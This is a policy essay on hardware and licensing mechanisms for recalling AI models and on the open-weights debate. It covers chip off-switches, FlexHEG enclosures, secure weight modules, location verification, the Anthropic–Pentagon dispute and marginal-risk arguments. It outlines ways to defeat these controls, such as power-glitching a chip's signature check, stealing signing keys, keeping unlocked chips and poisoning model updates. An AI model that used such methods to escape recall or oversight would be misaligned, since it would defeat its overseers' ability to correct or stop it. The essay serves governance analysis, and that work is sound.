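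A licence check in firmware needs two security features that many chips already have. One stops the chip from starting with firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and the other stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the check. NVIDIA's H100 appears to have both, according to the company's documentation. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could distribute it within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years.

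Firmware alone would not stop a skilled attacker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the new firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the replacement.

Even if the lock cannot be bypassed, it controls the chip rather than the model. If a hospital uses the same chips to run a recalled chatbot and to read scans, withholding the licence stops both. The regulator could instead renew the licence on condition that the hospital deletes the chatbot, but it would then have to inspect the hospital or take its word, as with an ordinary legal order. The hospital could also copy the chatbot to a computer without the lock. Offline licensing is better suited to disabling stolen or smuggled chips,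 which was one of its original purposes.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip relies on a single licence check, an attacker who defeats that check can use the whole chip. To prevent this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls a minor but essential job, such as routing data from one part of the chip to another.

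When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, and the owner sends these numbers to the authority, which returns a signed licence for each one. A valid licence raises the block's allowance, and each operation lowers it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. The blocks contain only the public half of the signing key, so an attacker who reads it can check licences but not create them.

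If an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, the chance of disabling all the blocks on a chip with 1,000 of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who found a design error common to every block, or stole the private key that signs licences, could bypass every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs and using different keys for different batches of chips.

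The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty one could stop legitimate work.

The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, for example by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. A recall can fail on a much smaller scale, since eight H100s are enough to run a very large open-weight model. An attack that costs too much to repeat on thousands of chips may still be affordable for eight. The off-switch is also no more selective than offline licensing. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights only as future work.

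### FlexHEG: a processor that checks the rules

To control individual models, a chip needs some way to examine what it is running. The most detailed proposal is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British research-funding agency. The proposed system, FlexHEG, has three main parts.

The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits beside the AI chip and checks that chip's work against a set of rules. Its design would be open source so that outsiders could look for hidden functions. They can examine a small processor more easily than a whole AI chip, and its maker can publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

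The interlock gives the guarantee processor control because it sits on the only route by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, where it can read, encrypt or block whatever passes. Petrie and Aarne think the most practical place for it is the network card, which already handles traffic between machines and which another company can replace. They roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic between GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's. If the interlock sat between the chip and its memory, where far more data passes, the figure would be about 11%.

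The secure enclosure surrounds all of this. One version has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance. Sensors detect the change and trigger a response, using battery power if necessary. At a minimum, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy itself, for example by releasing a stored charge into the chip or by permanently flipping thousands of tiny one-way switches that must be in a particular setting for the chip to work.

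A chip of this kind can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also cannot open it for repairs. Putting many chips in one enclosure simplifies the design but raises the chance that one of them will fail.

Experts disagree about how well such enclosures would resist attack. Petrie and Aarne found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the main US standard. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had been able to break every hardware security module, a device for guarding keys, that they had got hold of. Both accounts may be right if few researchers have had access to the best devices. Petrie and Aarne think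 a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that adapting existing enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work.

### Recalling one model from approved-model chips

An authority could recall a faulty model more reliably if FlexHEG chips ran only models on an approved list, because it could then remove the model from the list. If it instead sent every chip the hash of the model's file and banned it, a holder could evade the ban by changing one weight slightly, since a hash matches only exact copies.

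The owner then has to install the new list, and an unwilling owner would not. Petrie and Aarne propose to force the change with licences that state the oldest version of the rules a chip may use. A chip with an older version would stop working. The recall is therefore not complete until the last licence expires. Petrie and colleagues give the example that a chip might have to update every three months. That wait would be acceptable for a minor fault but far too long for a dangerous capability. Shorter licences would involve the same trade-off as shorter key leases.

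An approved list would also affect people who have nothing to do with the recalled model. A bank that fine-tunes its model every week would need 52 approvals a year, unless the authority approved the training program and accepted every model it produced. Researchers who write unusual software would have to show that it was not a disguised unapproved model.

The guarantee processor would have to tell these cases apart, which is difficult because a single chip's work looks like ordinary multiplication whichever model is running. One solution is to restrict users to a fixed set of commands that the processor can interpret. Another is to have developers declare their calculations in advance and let the processor check samples. Petrie and Aarne prefer the second method because it leaves developers more freedom, but say it needs significant research. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*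 included among its unsolved questions how to make weights run only with a licence that the chip verifies.

To prevent abuse of the licence system, the FlexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues also suggests that authorities could permanently approve certain models, so that nobody could later use the system to take them away. This would work against recall, and they acknowledge that people may discover a model's full dangers only long after its release. A developer that wants to keep a model recallable should not have it permanently approved.

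FlexHEG can avoid the problem of recognising models if the weights are never readable outside approved chips. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which a developer encrypts a model so that only particular FlexHEG devices can decrypt it, and only while the required safeguards are running. The developer can recall the model by ending those devices' permission to decrypt it, and the same chips could keep running other models.

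### A device that never releases the weights

The secure weight module goes further by giving the model its own hardware. A trusted execution environment depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would replace them with a single device that has no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their July 2026 security agenda ranked the module eighth in importance.

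The developer would load the weights into a store that can be written only once. Inputs, intermediate results and answers would occupy a separate area of memory, connected to the store by fixed pathways that cannot carry the weights out. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. Users could get answers from the device but would have no command for copying the model. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections work.

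Gekker and colleagues propose the module as a defence against theft, so a developer that wanted to recall a model would have to add an expiring key or a licence counter. If the counter ran out, the device would stop answering and nobody would have a readable copy to move elsewhere. This would truly recall that one model, even from unwilling holders, as long as nobody breached the enclosure.

Replacing the model is harder. If the store really can be written only once, the developer has to ship a new module to correct the model. A store that accepts a second model would make this easier, but would also give an attacker another function to exploit.

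The finished module is several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to government attacks will take 18 months to four years, and engineers also have to fit a full AI processor inside the enclosure. The agenda suggests keeping the loss of speed below 10%. It treats distillation as an open problem. The device could return less detailed output, add noise or check for suspicious patterns of questions, though the first two would make it less useful to honest customers.

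Smaller devices need protection too. *Tessera* describes recovering every weight of three small models from an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer used in robots and cameras, without exploiting any flaw. The paper projects that its own design for protecting weights would reach 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed. A phone or camera maker could combine this design with an expiring key, although the design lacks the secure weight module's defences against someone who opens the chip.

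### Models fixed in silicon

A manufacturer can also build the weights into the chip's circuits. Taalas did this with Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models. Its HC1 chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second and draws about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). The chip is fast because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory. The chipmaker AMD announced in August 2026 that it was buying Taalas, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports.

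A chip like this has no weight file for the user to copy. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a similar "one model, one chip" design, estimates that extracting the weights from the chip would cost 25 times as much as taking them from software. That would deter many thieves, but one successful extraction would be enough to leak the weights. The protection makes no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, because its weights are already free to download.

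The developer cannot repair such a model by sending out a new file. Nexithon Technologies reports that an HC1 can accept a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's behaviour, but any larger change needs a new chip. An adapter might correct a tendency to flatter users, but it would be an unreliable way to remove a dangerous capability, since the original weights would remain on the chip and an uncooperative holder might run the model without the adapter.

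A new chip takes about two months to produce, according to *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The developer then has to send replacements to every customer and collect the old chips, as a carmaker would with a faulty part. One advantage over a software recall is that the manufacturer can work out what share of the chips has come back, because it knows how many it made and can give each a serial number.

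Large models are much harder to build permanently into a chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) calculates that a straightforward version would need more than 200 sets of photomasks, the expensive stencils manufacturers use to print circuits, and proposes a layout that would need far fewer. A compromise is to build in only the model's structure. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip designed for one architecture, with weights the user loads, so a corrected model with the same architecture needs no new hardware. But the weights are then a file again, which the developer has to protect in some other way.

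### The chips already in use

An unlocked copy of a model runs on any ordinary chip with enough memory. If someone has published the weights, an authority that wants to use chip rules to stop people from running the model must therefore control nearly every chip that can run it. This becomes harder as models become more efficient and run on cheaper machines.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for developing frontier models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. New hardware would therefore displace the old 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. If they started in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034.

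That estimate is too optimistic for recall, because it counts a chip as displaced once nobody wants it for training the most advanced models. The same chip can run existing models for much longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If this continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide only about 8% of the total after three years, but their number would fall only as owners scrapped them. The falling share would help to reduce ordinary use of a faulty model but would do little to stop one determined group from running a dangerous model on old hardware.

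People could evade chip-based enforcement by stockpiling chips that lack the mechanism or secretly manufacturing more, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The paper also notes that someone would have to compromise many chips to break rules on developing AI, but only a few to break rules on deploying or fine-tuning it. Recall is a rule on deployment, so it is among the hardest rules to enforce through chips.

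There are faster ways to reach existing hardware. A manufacturer could add licensing through a firmware update, and Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. This would persuade most large companies, but a holder who wanted to keep running a recalled model would not install the update. Companies could also fit FlexHEG components to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop such a system, including 2 to 10 person-years on an enclosure that shows signs of tampering and 10 to 40 on the guarantee processor. Those figures cover research, not the cost of equipping data centres. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that customers would consider a 1–2% increase in hardware prices a significant burden, or 5% if regulation required it.

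The alternative to covering every chip is to keep the weights on approved ones. A developer that releases a new model only in encrypted form, for sealed devices or FlexHEG chips, can recall it no matter how many ordinary chips exist, because those chips cannot decrypt it. This works from the first device sold. But it gives up open release, and it comes too late for models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. Developers would also have to protect the weights during training, before they reach the sealed devices.

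### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

US politicians have focused more on chip smuggling than on recalling models. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to help prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

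A location check can work by timing. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time t, the distance d to the chip cannot be more than

d ≤ c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing its signing key and answering from somewhere else. Petrie and colleagues expect the method usually to identify a country and not a building.

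For a recall, location data could at most show an inspector which large data centres to visit, because it does not reveal which model a chip is running and cannot stop the chip from running it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accordingly assesses location verification as a tool for enforcing export controls. However, if chips had to keep proving their location in order to work, whoever runs the trusted computers could disable a chip by not responding to it.

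In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, "of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

NVIDIA's products support Foster's version. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that a year later NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool to confirm the identity and location of their NVIDIA products for audits by the Commerce Department. Neoclouds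 are newer companies that mainly rent out AI hardware. This makes location checks a condition of doing business with NVIDIA even without the bill, but only for customers the company chooses to cover.

### Who should be able to switch chips off

NVIDIA has objected much more strongly to remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. He warned that hackers and hostile governments would find and use them, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. His example was the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. He also rejected comparisons with the remote-wipe function on a phone, because the phone's owner controls it.

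A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. But a Chinese customer has good reason to worry about any switch that the US government could order NVIDIA to use. In June 2026, a US order cut off users worldwide from two of Anthropic's models within hours. An order to disable chips could also stop a customer's own models and everything else running on those chips.

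Supporters of hardware controls accept much of this. Petrie and colleagues write that a global system for controlling the use of AI chips would have significant potential for abuse, and they propose several protections. One is to divide control among several parties. If a licence needs signatures from k of n authorities, no single authority can issue it alone, and the chips stop only if at least

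n − k + 1

authorities refuse to sign. With five authorities and three signatures required, any three can stop the chips. If all five must sign, any one of them can, which makes an emergency recall quick but gives every government a kill switch. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse, and a single friendly government can keep a dangerous model running. Adding more parties does not settle the dispute, because they still have to choose between preventing abuse and being able to act quickly.

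Dividing the keys answers part of Reber's argument, since a hacker would have to steal several of them. It also creates a new risk, because if enough authorities lost their keys, nobody could issue licences and every chip would eventually stop. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places.

Open designs address the fear of hidden functions. The manufacturer would publish the design of the guarantee processor, and experts from each country would take chips at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the published plans. The chip would still have an off-switch, but buyers could check who controlled it and what it did. A chip could also fall back to a basic set of permitted uses when its licence expired, so that a hostile authority could not make it useless, but then the authority could not reliably correct a mistake in that basic set.

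Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that reports how people use a chip but never blocks anything. It would give governments no new power to coerce users, so countries might accept it sooner. It could help verify that a known data centre had stopped running a recalled model, but someone would still have to make the data centre stop.

Even with these protections, a country can refuse to buy the chips. China can encourage its companies to use domestic processors, and it has more reason to do so if American chips come with a switch under American control. Every chip sold without a lock is also another place to run an unlocked copy of a model.

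## What open release offers and what a recall power would cost

Many users of open-weight models want to be able to keep using a tool even after its supplier, or the supplier's government, wants them to stop. Countries that refuse to buy chips with a foreign off-switch want the same thing. A recall power would take that ability away, but it is compatible with some of the other reasons people want open weights.

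### What holders gain from having the weights

Supporters of open release often present its benefits as a single argument. The table lists them separately and shows how each would be affected by four ways of keeping a model recallable. It omits tamper-resistant safeguards because they mainly affect modification.

| Benefit | Hosted access | Licence with a recall clause | Sealed model with a key lease | Approved-model chips |
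|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Depends on the host's terms | Kept | Kept, if the software reports nothing back | Kept, if the chip reports nothing back |
| Offline use | Lost | Kept | Limited by the lease | Limited by the chip's licence |
| Repeatable research | Lost when the host retires the version | Kept until a recall | Approved experiments only | Kept while the model stays on the list |
| Modification | Hosted fine-tuning only | Kept | Approved programs only | Each new version needs approval |
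| Competition and price | Weak | Mostly kept | Weak, unless the developer licenses rival hosts | Kept, if any developer can get on the list |
| Continuity if the supplier fails | Lost | Kept | Lost, unless someone else can renew leases | Depends on the authority |
| Independence from a foreign power | Lost | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost to whoever controls the list |

The licence does well in this table mainly because it is the weakest way to recall a model. People who have a copy of the model can ignore the recall, so they keep nearly every benefit of open release.

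Privacy is the easiest benefit of open release to keep when a model can be recalled, because the developer of a sealed model can end its lease without seeing the customer's data. Offline use is harder to keep, because it requires a longer lease, which makes recall slower.

When a host retires a model, nobody can repeat the published experiments that used it. A developer could reduce this loss by leaving a recalled model with an independent archive, where approved researchers could still study the model and the fault that led to its recall. But the developer should not choose the researchers, since some of them will be checking its claims.

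Being able to modify a model matters most to people the developer did not have in mind, such as a university adapting it to a language with few speakers. If the model is hosted or sealed, a recall also takes away the university's own work.

Open weights also let many companies sell access to the same model and compete on price. Nvidia's July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also signed by Microsoft, Meta and others, argues that this lowers costs and keeps customers from being locked in to one provider. There is little direct evidence of the economic effect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and relied on related cases, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. They also cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. These figures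 make a large economic benefit plausible but don't measure it.

A customer could ask the supplier to deposit a spare renewal key with a third party, which could use it only if the supplier went out of business. This would keep the model running after a bankruptcy, but someone would have to decide whether the third party could also order a recall. If nobody could order one, the model could keep running indefinitely.

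### Independence and the sovereignty debate

In AI debates, "sovereignty" usually means a country's ability to run the systems it relies on without another government's permission. The US order that cut off two Claude models worldwide in June 2026 made this a practical concern. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists erratic export controls among the obstacles to the US effort to sell its AI to allies.

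Many of the strongest downloadable models come from China, and that supply is uncertain too. In July, President Xi Jinping called for open source, but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. The same month, China's Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). By August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging three-tier policy, under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

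In October, Beijing published draft export controls on AI. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) says China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

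Open weights therefore protect a country from losing a model it already has, which is valuable in an emergency, but they don't guarantee access to later versions. A ministry in Brazil that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, but its copy will fall behind as newer models appear elsewhere.

Free weights can also lead to other kinds of dependence. Lawfare compares China's open models with its earlier sales of telecoms equipment in Africa. Ethiopia came to rely on a Chinese-built network and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover its bargaining position. The comparison is fair where a country also buys the chips, cloud services and support for a model, but weaker where engineers can run the same file on equipment from several suppliers. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) sensibly advise governments to find out how people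 deploy these models before making policy.

### The Pentagon's fear of being switched off

The US military has also worried about a supplier's power over its AI. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon later demanded permission for "all lawful uses", Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Within days, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

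A Pentagon memo justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a court filing suggesting that Anthropic might do this if it felt the military was crossing its "red lines".

Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It cannot see the military's prompts either. To update Claude, it has to supply a new model, which the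 Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use.

The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, a senior official said Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the time the court ruled, the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

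Courts have reached different results on two separate designations of Anthropic. On 27 August, the district court in San Francisco found the first unlawful because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and because the statute was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second, which had a different legal basis (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The vote was two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

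The undisputed facts matter more than the rulings for judging whether a model can be recalled. Anthropic had never published Claude Gov's weights, yet it could not recall the copies on military systems. A developer can recall a closed model only where it or a cooperative partner still controls the machines.

The case also suggests that some important customers will reject a recall mechanism. If Claude Gov had needed a key lease from Anthropic, the Pentagon's original fear would have been technically sound. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, but a lease would have let it enforce them. The Pentagon could accept a lease if it could renew the key itself, but Anthropic could then no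 longer recall the model.

### How a recall power can do harm

Even an honest authority will recall some models by mistake. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have a dangerous fault, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 sound ones, so about 73% of the recalls will be mistaken. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous models are rare and the test is imperfect. An authority should therefore begin with a short, reversible suspension where it can, while it runs a second, independent test.

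A government may also use a recall power to punish a company or its customers. After the president's order in February, the agency that runs the federal government's shared AI service said it would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within about a week. The court found no sign that the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. An agency is free to stop buying a product, but a general recall power would let officials with the same motives cut off private users too.

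Commercial abuse of a recall power is less dramatic than other kinds and probably more likely. If switching to another model would cost a customer $500,000, the supplier can raise the renewal price by almost that much before the customer has a reason to leave. The supplier could also invent a safety concern to retire an old model and sell a new one. A customer with downloaded weights can refuse both because its copy will keep working. A contract can limit the abuse by fixing the renewal price and letting an independent body decide whether a safety recall is justified.

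An attacker who took control of the recall channel could stop every copy at once, perhaps during a wider attack when hospitals or power companies needed them most. Worse, if the same channel also delivers replacements, the attacker could install a model that appears normal but follows hidden instructions. The government's argument about "poisoned" updates concerns a supplier, but it also applies to someone who steals the channel. Developers should use different keys for stopping a model and replacing it, and let customers test a replacement before installing it. These steps slow replacement, but the faulty model can stay off in the meantime.

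### The case against irreversible release

Most of these mistakes and abuses can be undone. A wrongly suspended model can be restored, though its users will have lost time and perhaps money. But a developer that wrongly publishes a dangerous model cannot recall it. Even the industry letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This irreversibility is the best argument against open release for models near a dangerous threshold, because it holds even if the developer is usually right.

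Open models have so far done less damage than some people feared. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The record is reassuring about models of similar ability to those already released, but much less so about stronger ones. The strongest open models are also catching up with closed ones.

How far open models have caught up with closed ones depends on the measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the difference in performance at about 15%. In August 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Yet in the British test of its cyber capabilities, it was far behind the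 frontier. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to danger, but a small general gap leaves developers less time to learn from a closed model before someone releases an open model that matches it.

The people a dangerous release would harm may get nothing from it. A company that downloads a model accepts some risk in return for a benefit, but a person infected with an engineered virus had no such choice. If developers and users count only their own gains and losses, they will release and use models more than is good for everyone. Recall powers also affect people who did not choose them, such as patients whose hospital loses its model, but the worst harm from a release could be far larger and would be permanent.

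The industry letter replies that defenders need powerful models too, and that open ones let many teams find and fix weaknesses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the letter in a piece published by the company. He supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities and opposes banning open weights as a category. But he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

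Amodei's distinction between fields is sound, although his company sells closed models and competes with open ones. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it, sometimes within days, though many organisations install fixes slowly. Developing a vaccine takes much longer, however good the model is. The letter's argument is therefore stronger for cyber capabilities than for biological ones.

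### Comparing a release with what already exists

Supporters of open release often argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do:

M = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without it)

If a search engine or an older open model would help an attacker just as much, M is close to zero and withholding the new model achieves little. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* applies this idea to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox. It asks whether restricting one provider controls the capability itself or only who can use it easily.

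A regulator should compare a model with its alternatives, because otherwise it might ban a harmless model for repeating a textbook. Even when alternatives exist, it may be worth controlling who can easily use a capability. A skilled team might assemble an attack from several weaker tools, while a novice needs one model that can do most of the steps. The comparison should therefore cover several kinds of attacker and measure the dangerous skill directly.

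The estimated risk of a release also depends on the baseline used. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point. Each increase is small, but together they add five points. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one, nobody has to justify the total. Regulators should therefore also compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

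A hosted model is a misleading baseline for judging the risk of an open release, because the host may later improve its safeguards or switch it off, while copies of an open model would remain. If the two models give an attacker equal help today, publishing may seem to add no risk. The developer should still include the lost chance of a remedy in the risk of publishing.

If a rival would publish an equally capable model in six months anyway, releasing now adds six months of extra risk rather than a permanent increase. Developers should be careful with this argument, because the rival may be reasoning the same way. It is strongest when the rival has already announced a release date and weakest when the developer is well ahead.

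### US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report that used the marginal-risk approach. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The report advised the Biden administration and is now mainly of historical interest.

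The Commerce Department reasoned similarly when it exempted open weights from its January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration later rescinded. It said the benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that, as a side effect, countries facing limits on American closed models would have a reason to turn to open ones.

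Since then, the US government has treated advanced open models as strategically valuable but worried about Chinese ones. In July 2026, officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Amodei objected that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition but do little for safety, since the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. In August, Cheung and Wang still saw no US legal tools for regulating weights after publication.

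### Free speech and the licensing of weights

If the US government required developers to get permission before publishing weights, they might challenge the rule on First Amendment free speech grounds. The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department refused him permission under its export rules to share an encryption program and a paper about it. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech.

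People can read source code but not model weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a safety law can restrict their transmission because of what the weights do. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code, which expresses far more. The opposing view, also in Lawfare, is that language models are built from human speech, so rules aimed at them deserve strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

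The safety argument seems stronger for a narrow rule, such as one covering models that substantially help people make biological weapons. Even then, the argument would not easily extend to a research paper that explains how to train such a model, so a government might be able to block the release of the model file but not the publication of the training method. The argument also would not justify restricting a model because officials dislike its political answers.

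Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. When officials license speech, US courts already require protections such as clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. The same protections would suit a recall order, except that in urgent cases the government might need to suspend a model first and justify the suspension to a court within days.

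Developers have some First Amendment protection even if model weights are not speech. In the August ruling, Anthropic won its free speech claim because of its public statements about AI and the military. A government that recalls a model to punish its developer's opinions could therefore violate the First Amendment, even if it had the power to recall the same model for safety reasons.

### Staged, delayed and restricted release

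Staged release is one of several compromises that try to keep most of the benefits of openness while reducing the chance of an irreversible mistake. However, rare misuse may not appear while few people have access. If 10,000 trial users produce no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Among 3 million later users, that would mean up to 900 incidents. Hosted trials also reveal little about what people could do by fine-tuning the weights, so the developer has to test that separately before the last stage.

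Delayed release means keeping a model hosted for a fixed period before publishing its weights. By then, defenders may have fixed the weaknesses it can find, and rivals may have made its abilities common. Waiting makes sense if

q · H > D

where q is the chance that the delay will reveal a danger or allow a defence, H is the harm this would prevent, and D is the value people lose by waiting. With a 2% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm, a delay is worth up to $200 million. The objection is that researchers and small companies always get older models, while the developer sells the latest one. A delay of a few months would also do little against a biological threat if the defence takes years.

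Another option is to give access only to verified users. After the June shut-off, selected American organisations got Mythos back before the public got Fable. *The Once and Future Fable 5* describes this as an ad hoc licensing regime. Verification lets hospitals and security teams use a model that would be dangerous if everyone had access. But it favours large, well-connected organisations, and a foreign university or a small charity may have no way to qualify. If verified users receive the weights rather than hosted access alone, a single leak can make the model available to anyone.

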